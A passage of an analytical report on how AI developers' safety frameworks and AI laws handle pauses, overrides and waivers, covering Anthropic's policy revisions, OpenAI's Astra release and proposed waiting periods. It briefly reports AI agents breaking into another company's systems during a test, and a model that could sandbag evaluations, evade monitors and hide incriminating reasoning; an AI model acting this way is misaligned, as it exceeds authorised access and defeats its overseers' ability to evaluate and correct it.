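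The October 2024 version contained a wider exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered the requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The earlier example had been a rogue state, but an ordinary competitor could now be grounds for an override.

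Anthropic does not seem to have used either exception, but it did replace parts of the automatic rules around them with discretion. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in 2024 the company turned one threshold, for AI that can copy itself and operate independently, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

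Some of the 2024 changes followed breaches. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin in the policy. The new version allowed six months between evaluations and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that the deadline had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. These are good reasons, and three days probably did no harm, but a commitment constrains a company less if the company can rewrite it after a breach.

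Anthropic made a more awkwardly timed change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders excluded were the most capable ones working for a state. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees mattered much less. That may well be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year before applying the standard.

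### The February 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, the next threshold in its safety policy that would have required further safeguards. It added that ruling out this capability with confidence was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

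Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are demanding. For example, a developer whose AI could automate AI research should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't.

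The company's main reason was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Karnofsky and the GovAI analysis also cited the pressure on anyone who must declare a threshold crossed when doing so would trigger a costly pause.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which rivals press ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Even without the rewrite, the 2024 exception would have let the company lower its requirements if that happened. The rewrite therefore matters most when Anthropic does not know how its rivals will behave.

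The old policy required Anthropic to pause by default and allowed an exception only if a rival was careless. The new policy lets Anthropic continue by default and requires it to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed its competitors' safeguards before continuing. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

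The second condition is hard to meet because it fails if even one close competitor is careless. Suppose there are four close competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety case. The chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all four, so the chance that it has to delay is even lower.

The new policy puts some controls on the argument that rivals make Anthropic's own caution pointless, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis. If the company decides that the industry's systems pose a high risk, and uses this argument to help justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role", the board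 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

This second requirement is a real check, because the trustees do not lose money when a model is late. But Anthropic's executives will probably be the first to judge whether an argument played a major part or a minor one, much as the minister in the tariff model decides whether times are exceptional. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote by the trust could call the comparison with rivals a supporting consideration.

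### What Anthropic had promised

Critics said that Anthropic's staff had described the earlier policy as binding and that people outside the company had relied on this. In October 2023, for example, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued in a forum post called *RSPs are pauses done right* that advocates of a pause should ask for policies of this kind, with stated conditions for stopping and resuming.

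Anthropic's own documents partly support the critics. The changelog describes the 2024 version as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The introduction to version 3.4 makes the old policy sound stricter than it was. It describes a commitment to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", although the 2024 exception depended on what other developers did.

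Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy and says it always meant the policy to be a living document. A careful reader in 2023 could have seen that the board had the power to remove the pause. The texts therefore support Anthropic's claim that it was allowed to change the rule. Employees may still have given outsiders a stronger impression than the texts justified, but a few quotations cannot show how common that was.

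This dispute matters to whether reputation can substitute for a rule. A company that calls something a commitment immediately gains trust from customers, recruits and legislators. If it can later cite the amendment clause with little consequence, it has gained that trust with a weaker promise than many people thought it had made.

### The four versions that followed

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the unconditional commitment to pause. In version 3.1, it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It already had that freedom, and nobody had suggested that the policy prevented it from being more careful.

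Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Under version 3.0, the company only had to consult the trust about the reviewers.

Version 3.3 broadened the range of new chemical and biological weapons its threshold covers, but raised the level of capability the AI must have. The February threshold covered AI that significantly helped expert teams produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The later text covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the AI must also be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, which is a higher bar than significant help. It is unclear which change matters more.

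Version 3.4 required Anthropic to share a fully unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who had regular clearance, so fewer employees might be able to check the company's reasoning. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information to explain the change. However, the same version required the company to disclose when it had redacted something from the public report.

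The threshold for automated AI research changed most often. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. After readers found this ambiguous, Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic calculates that if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it grow about 81-fold.

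In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. Suppose a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and automated researchers doubled it again. The threshold would not be met, although the company would by then depend heavily on automated research. Anthropic answers that progress might continue at the same speed in that case, and that the threshold is meant to detect AI that improves itself faster and faster. This answer is coherent, but it leaves out a situation that the February version may have been meant to catch.

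### A threshold met on expectation

The July text sets two ways to meet this threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely.

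The words "or expect" make this a forecast trigger. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier METR, which had access to internal data, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research was probably the main cause. Its estimate is close to the threshold but covers only well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's definition concerns overall capabilities.

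The forecaster here was the developer, not an outside panel as in the running example. Under the July policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decisions on risk assessments and any plans that depend on them. They inform the board and the trust afterwards, unless marginal risk plays a major role.

Crossing the threshold had modest consequences. The policy classes a model that does so as "highly capable" and requires at least one external reviewer to examine any risk report on it whose public version omits information essential for judging the risk. The reviewer sees almost everything and can publish criticism, but cannot stop a release. Such a review seems likely, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

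The threshold also activates the two conditional promises to delay. Neither clearly applied in November, because Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up, or strong evidence that all the rivals close to it had adequate safeguards. The policy's other plans for this level, such as ambitious security research and close monitoring of all internal AI development, do not depend on competitors but do not require a pause.

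The November announcement fits Karnofsky's argument about the incentive not to declare thresholds. Once a crossing led mainly to more scrutiny instead of a pause, Anthropic declared one based on a forecast, before it had observed the doubling. The milder consequences are only one possible explanation, because METR's findings may also have made silence difficult, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks being sued. If they do explain the announcement, the rewrite made Anthropic more honest about crossing the threshold by removing most of the consequences of crossing it.

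### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI also has an exception for competition, with stricter conditions than Anthropic's 2024 footnote. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer creates or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, so a prediction that a rival is about to do it is not enough.

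Three more conditions apply. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard. The first condition is supposed to prevent a large drop in safeguards, but several companies could each satisfy it and together still add a lot of risk. Suppose a careless release creates a 10 percent risk of severe harm, and five other companies respond by relaxing their safeguards. If each adds 1 percentage point and considers that too little to be meaningful,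 the total rises to about 15 percent.

The decision belongs to OpenAI's chief executive or someone they choose. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the same leadership appoints its members and can act without it. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but the board has to notice the problem and step in. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board and the trust must approve beforehand any decision that depends heavily on marginal risk.

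The clause appeared in a broader revision that removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk (Fortune, 2025). Experts were divided over the revision. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to newer dangers, such as models that evade their safeguards.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards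 that would meet a Critical standard.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI faced this threshold for the first time. It had already had a serious accident in which agents running on an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A different unreleased model, Astra, then did so well on internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, as it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

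The April 2025 framework still seems to have been in force throughout the episode. The table compares its requirements with OpenAI's actions.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | Requirement in the 2025 text | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Extra safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or is forecast to | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
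| 18 August | May be Critical | Same | Kept its largest planned training run and many other tasks on hold, while some Astra work continued |
| 28 August | No public finding yet | Same | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Halt until Critical-level safeguards are specified; reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Critical | Same | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

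Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on how strictly one reads the instruction to halt. The 2025 text describes safeguards for the High level in some detail but none for Critical. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra as soon as it thought the model might be Critical, and resumed only after specifying safeguards for that level. OpenAI specified them while some of the work continued.

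On a looser reading, "cannot rule out" is not a finding that the model had reached the threshold, so OpenAI only had to add safeguards in August, which it did. Those safeguards were in place by the time it designated Astra as Critical, so no halt was required. The wording permits this reading, and OpenAI kept running evaluations during August, which could innocently explain the wait. But a company that decides both when a model has crossed the threshold and when its safeguards are adequate can time the two findings to coincide.

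OpenAI also missed an expectation in its 2025 framework, which anticipated another update before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document in August. When OpenAI designated Astra, its *Path to Astra* linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training practices as still in progress. OpenAI therefore does not appear to have designated Astra under the new framework.

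The slowdown still came at great cost to OpenAI's research and delayed it, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Not all of this was due to the trigger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a two-week pause in some training followed the Hugging Face break-in. The suspicion that Astra was Critical led to stricter security and monitoring whenever the model used tools. The break-in, an embarrassing accident, may have slowed the company as much as the threshold did.

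OpenAI had evidence to support its decision to release Astra. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model targeted systems outside its task in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber functions, at first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

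OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could underperform on purpose in evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. It was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. The framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable remaining risk, so the chief executive or a delegate had to weigh these results against the more reassuring ones.

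OpenAI's account of the decision relied on a finding that the safeguards were good enough, not on the clause about careless rivals. Outsiders had little means of checking such a finding. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, more than two months after Astra's release, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

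The release came 27 days after the first warning, which is roughly consistent with the earlier point that a shorter hold is easier to enforce. OpenAI could build the missing safeguards within weeks, and it accepted that delay. Anthropic's leaders faced a possible pause with no obvious end and removed the commitment before it applied. Two companies are a small sample, but neither case shows that a voluntary framework would delay the release of a finished model for long.

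### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next decision was more cautious. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

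The 2025 framework did not require OpenAI to hold back a model that scored below a set threshold on these tests. It did require safeguards against misaligned models once a model's capabilities were dangerous enough, but OpenAI decided how good those safeguards had to be. The shelving therefore shows that executives sometimes use their discretion to hold a model back at some commercial cost. OpenAI had particular reason to be careful, because its agents had recently broken into another company's systems and it could expect blame for a second incident. A developer with a better recent record, or less money, might have decided differently.

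It is also hard to know how much OpenAI lost by shelving the model. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and the shelved successor was probably only somewhat better, so the company may have lost much less than if it had shelved its only competitive model.

### Google DeepMind's conditional promises

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised in February and September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" as thresholds. Early warning tests are meant to detect when a model is getting close to one. Under the February text, once a model reached one of the levels for misuse, the company could release it generally only if a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate.

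In the February text, Google DeepMind also made competition a general condition. It described some mitigations as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition has no procedure comparable to the one in OpenAI's clause, which requires a confirmed event and a public acknowledgement. Google DeepMind would hardly need an override, because it had not promised these mitigations unconditionally.

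The table compares the frameworks as written, and the last column gives their effect so far.

| Framework | Trigger | Grounds for override | Who decides | Publicity | Outside check | Has it bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to February 2026 | Model capability | Rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Company leadership | Acknowledge overall risk | Expert input | Stronger safeguards in 2025, but no pause |
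| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability, or observed or expected acceleration of research | Few needed, since delay applies only in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Redacted risk reports | Review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | Threshold met in November 2026; no known delay |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical capability | Confirmed rival system without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Acknowledge any adjustment | Optional; embedded assessors since November 2026 | Some Astra work paused and its release delayed by weeks |
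| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Critical capability level | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Corporate governance bodies | No set procedure for announcing a departure | At the company's choice | Extra safeguards after early warnings; no known delay |

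## Exceptions and waivers in AI law and in proposals to slow AI

A company can change its own safety framework whenever its leaders agree to, but a developer that wants to escape a law has to persuade a legislature, a regulator or a court. So far, few AI laws require developers to hold back a model when a specified condition is met. Most of the lobbying has therefore been about when duties start, or whether the law should include a duty to stop at all.

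### Europe's postponed high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems built into regulated products. No official had the authority to waive these dates.

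In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. They had a reasonable argument, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. In November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start of the duties to those standards. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after the Commission found that adequate standards and guidance were available, and AI built into products twelve months after. Even without that finding, the duties would have started by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of changes to digital law, which they saw as a rollback of people's rights.

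The proposal would have replaced a date with a condition that interested parties could influence. Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, and those experts would have had some reason to work slowly. The two final deadlines limited how much a company could gain from delays.

The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dropped the condition and made the final deadlines in the Commission's proposal the starting dates. Companies now know when they must comply, and a slow committee can't delay those dates. But if the standards had been ready by the end of 2026, the proposal would have started the stand-alone duties in mid-2027, about five months earlier than the law does.

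The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the first duties were due. Its stated reasons for the delay are late standards, late national regulators and rising costs. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar explanation. The shortage of standards was real, so the delay wasn't simply a favour to industry. Still, companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 got little benefit over those that had done nothing, which gained 16 months. The law calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays, but legislators can postpone the duties again if the measures are late.

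Postponing the duties also widens an older exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly, and a company that has sold one unit by then can keep selling identical ones. A stand-alone system launched in November 2027 will therefore escape duties it would have faced under the original timetable, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This rewards companies for launching early and for describing later changes as minor.

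Another exception, which looks more like an escape clause, lets the Commission limit particular duties where a different EU product law protects people at least as well. These grounds are narrow. The Commission must specify the products and duties, and either the European Parliament or the Council can block the decision within three months, or six if one of them asks for longer. The amendment goes further for machinery makers, taking machinery out of most of the AI Act and requiring the Commission to write comparable rules into machinery law by August 2028.

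None of these duties depends on a forecast of disaster. The AI Act's closest equivalent to the running example is a threshold for general-purpose models. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer has to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. Crossing the threshold doesn't require anyone to hold the model back, though the Commission can choose to order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

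### What California and New York left out

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also does not require developers to stop when a trigger is met. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, left these requirements out when he introduced SB 53. Legislators later removed the new bill's requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

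SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework. If a developer commits in its framework to a 90-day hold, California's attorney general could in principle sue it for breaking that commitment. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would matter little to a company with a leading model ready to sell. The developer can also avoid a violation by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

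New York came closer to imposing a duty to stop. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Technology trade groups lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with requirements close to California's. The changes removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

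The deleted ban would have depended on judgement rather than an automatic rule. The developer would have decided first whether a risk was "unreasonable", and a court might have reviewed that decision much later. The developer would also have faced the pressure against declaring danger that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Even so, the ban would have given the attorney general grounds to sue over a reckless release, which a duty to publish documents doesn't.

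Congress could override both state laws at once. In 2025 some members tried to stop states from regulating AI without setting federal rules instead, but the Senate voted the idea down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A federal ceiling on state rules would suit a developer better than a waiver, since the developer would need to win it only once.

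### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

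The accord sets no condition under which a company must delay a model, so there is nothing to override or waive. It also has no enforcer or penalty. A company that ignores it risks only criticism, and the critics would probably disagree about what the accord promised.

The accord may matter more for its effect on whether laws follow. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was just "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A developer that opposes a binding rule can now cite the accord as a reason to wait. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which weakens the case for self-policing.

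### Amodei's waiting period

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a much broader law. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

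The proposal would also limit how quickly developers could use AI to improve AI. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a developer would initially have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the passage in full.

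This is close to the hold in the running example, but it applies to one use of the model inside the company and needs no forecast. The agency can extend the wait, but nothing in the passage lets it shorten it. Campaigners would press for an extension and developers would resist, but a developer could not get the agency to waive the first 60 days. To avoid the wait, it would have to argue that the model wasn't significantly more capable or that its use of the model wasn't capability research.

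For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, a wait it has adopted "as an experiment". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. Häggström finds the offer absurdly small and objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too.

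Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said he might extend the delay if safety and security hadn't progressed enough by then, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports. The delay is entirely at the company's discretion, since Anthropic chose it, will judge the progress, and can end or extend it.

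Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected these promises to be expensive.

### How much time a wait would buy

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate how much of that time his proposed waiting period would provide. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, they found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37.

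The wait delays research so little because staff carry on with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would let them work 25 percent faster. In 60 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 48 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 12 days, not 60. Häggström's rough calculation gives a delay of 84 days, from six model generations with a 14-day wait each. This is higher than Gould and Bostock's 37 days because he generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

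Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates, which use different milestones.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---:|
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
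| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week training delay (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The two sets of results broadly agree, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. He notes that the estimates are medians of wide distributions, and he thinks the last one is slightly too low.

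By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait gains 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, because a 14-day wait gains 2.6 days for each day and the gain seems to fall as the wait gets longer.

Lifland likes waiting periods but wants longer ones. He prefers capping the computing power that developers use for AI research to Amodei's other idea of blocking models that reach capability thresholds before safety and security have kept up. A regulator can measure computing power, at least in principle, whereas deciding whether safeguards have kept up requires a judgement that developers will contest. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid such disputes given the current state of risk assessment. He still supports letting the government block models, because he trusts companies less to weigh the risks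 of their own work. His larger disagreement is that he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China.

### Stretching the exception for safety research

Both the proposed law and Anthropic's promise forbid only work meant to improve capabilities, so staff may use the new model immediately for safety and security. Amodei argues for slowing down because researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from today's models, and it would be odd to make time for safety research and then withhold the best tool for it.

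But a single project can have two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A search for security flaws in the training software may find ways to make it faster. Better monitoring of AI research agents lets a company run more of them. Tests written to expose bad behaviour can become training data for the next model. A manager who wants to use the new model early could honestly describe any of these as safety work.

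In the earlier example, the 60-day wait set capability research back 12 days. If staff can present 40 percent of that research as safety work and use the new model for it, the setback shrinks to 7.2 days. They can do this without lying, because each project only needs a plausible safety purpose. Even genuine safety work produces code and ideas that the capability teams can use immediately with the older model.

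*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), proposes a stricter version. A developer would file a fingerprint of each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with an auditor. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. An exception for safety testing would leave much less room for dispute than one for "safety research", but it would also stop researchers from using the new model to invent better safeguards.

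This version also has an explicit override. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, only to respond to a specific incident, and a standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision. Developers would find it harder to invent an incident than to invent hardship. However, the post's example is a patched model that counters a harmful one, so the first developer to qualify could be the one whose carelessness with its own model caused the damage.

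Developers could also avoid the wait by exploiting the definition of "significantly greater capabilities." Suppose the law covers any model at least 10 percent better than the one before, on some agreed measure. A developer could train a series of models that are each 8 percent better than the last, and none would have to wait. The forum post addresses this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second model in the series would then be almost 17 percent better and would have to wait. The post also proposes penalties for developers who wrongly claim that a model isn't covered.

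### Limits that rise as safeguards improve

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. A waiting period is one way to do this. Developers could instead agree on a limit to how capable AI may become, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate for the next stage.

The override would be part of such a plan, because everyone would expect the limit to move. The most important choice would be who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. If the developers decided together, they would all gain from saying yes, and no rival would have a reason to object. They might also need government help to make such an agreement. Amodei noted in September that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult.

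A limit also needs a measure of capability, which developers could game. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model has a lower perplexity.

If the limit were a perplexity of 5, a developer could stop training on text at 5.1 and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The model could become much better at hacking or research with little change in its perplexity. Nvidia similarly designed chips to fall just below the export thresholds.

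### Money and interests on both sides

In federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million on lobbying the US government in 2025. The year before, OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Leading the Future, a political group that spends on elections and favours light regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

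On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are small compared with what an AI company could gain from a change in the law. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A legal change that raised the value of such a company by 0.01% would add $200 million.

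These figures include industry money on both sides, and one of the largest known gifts on the safety side came from a developer. Anthropic would lose less from a waiting period that bound everyone than from one it observed alone. It has also asked for tougher penalties than the states adopted. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposed federal framework would tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeat violations. The proposal may be sincere, and it may also suit a company that expects to comply more easily than its rivals.

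Independent campaigners also have interests, since their funding and influence depend partly on how dangerous the public thinks AI is, although many of them could probably earn more working for a developer. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) urges safety advocates to press AI companies and California's government for a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months, and to lobby Congress and the president mainly if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. After such an incident, campaigners would be pressing hardest while the evidence about what went wrong was still incomplete.

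## Ways to design an override that resists lobbying

Few of the laws and proposals for AI set out a full procedure for lifting a hold, so drafters will have to borrow from banking, trade, budgets and central banking. In the earlier example, an override is better than the automatic rule only if 48r + L < 8g, where r is the rate of wrongful overrides, g is the rate of justified ones and L is the cost of lobbying. A rise of one percentage point in r cancels the benefit of a six-point rise in g. A safeguard against wrongful overrides can therefore be worth having even if it also blocks a fair number of justified ones.

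### Grounds that someone can check

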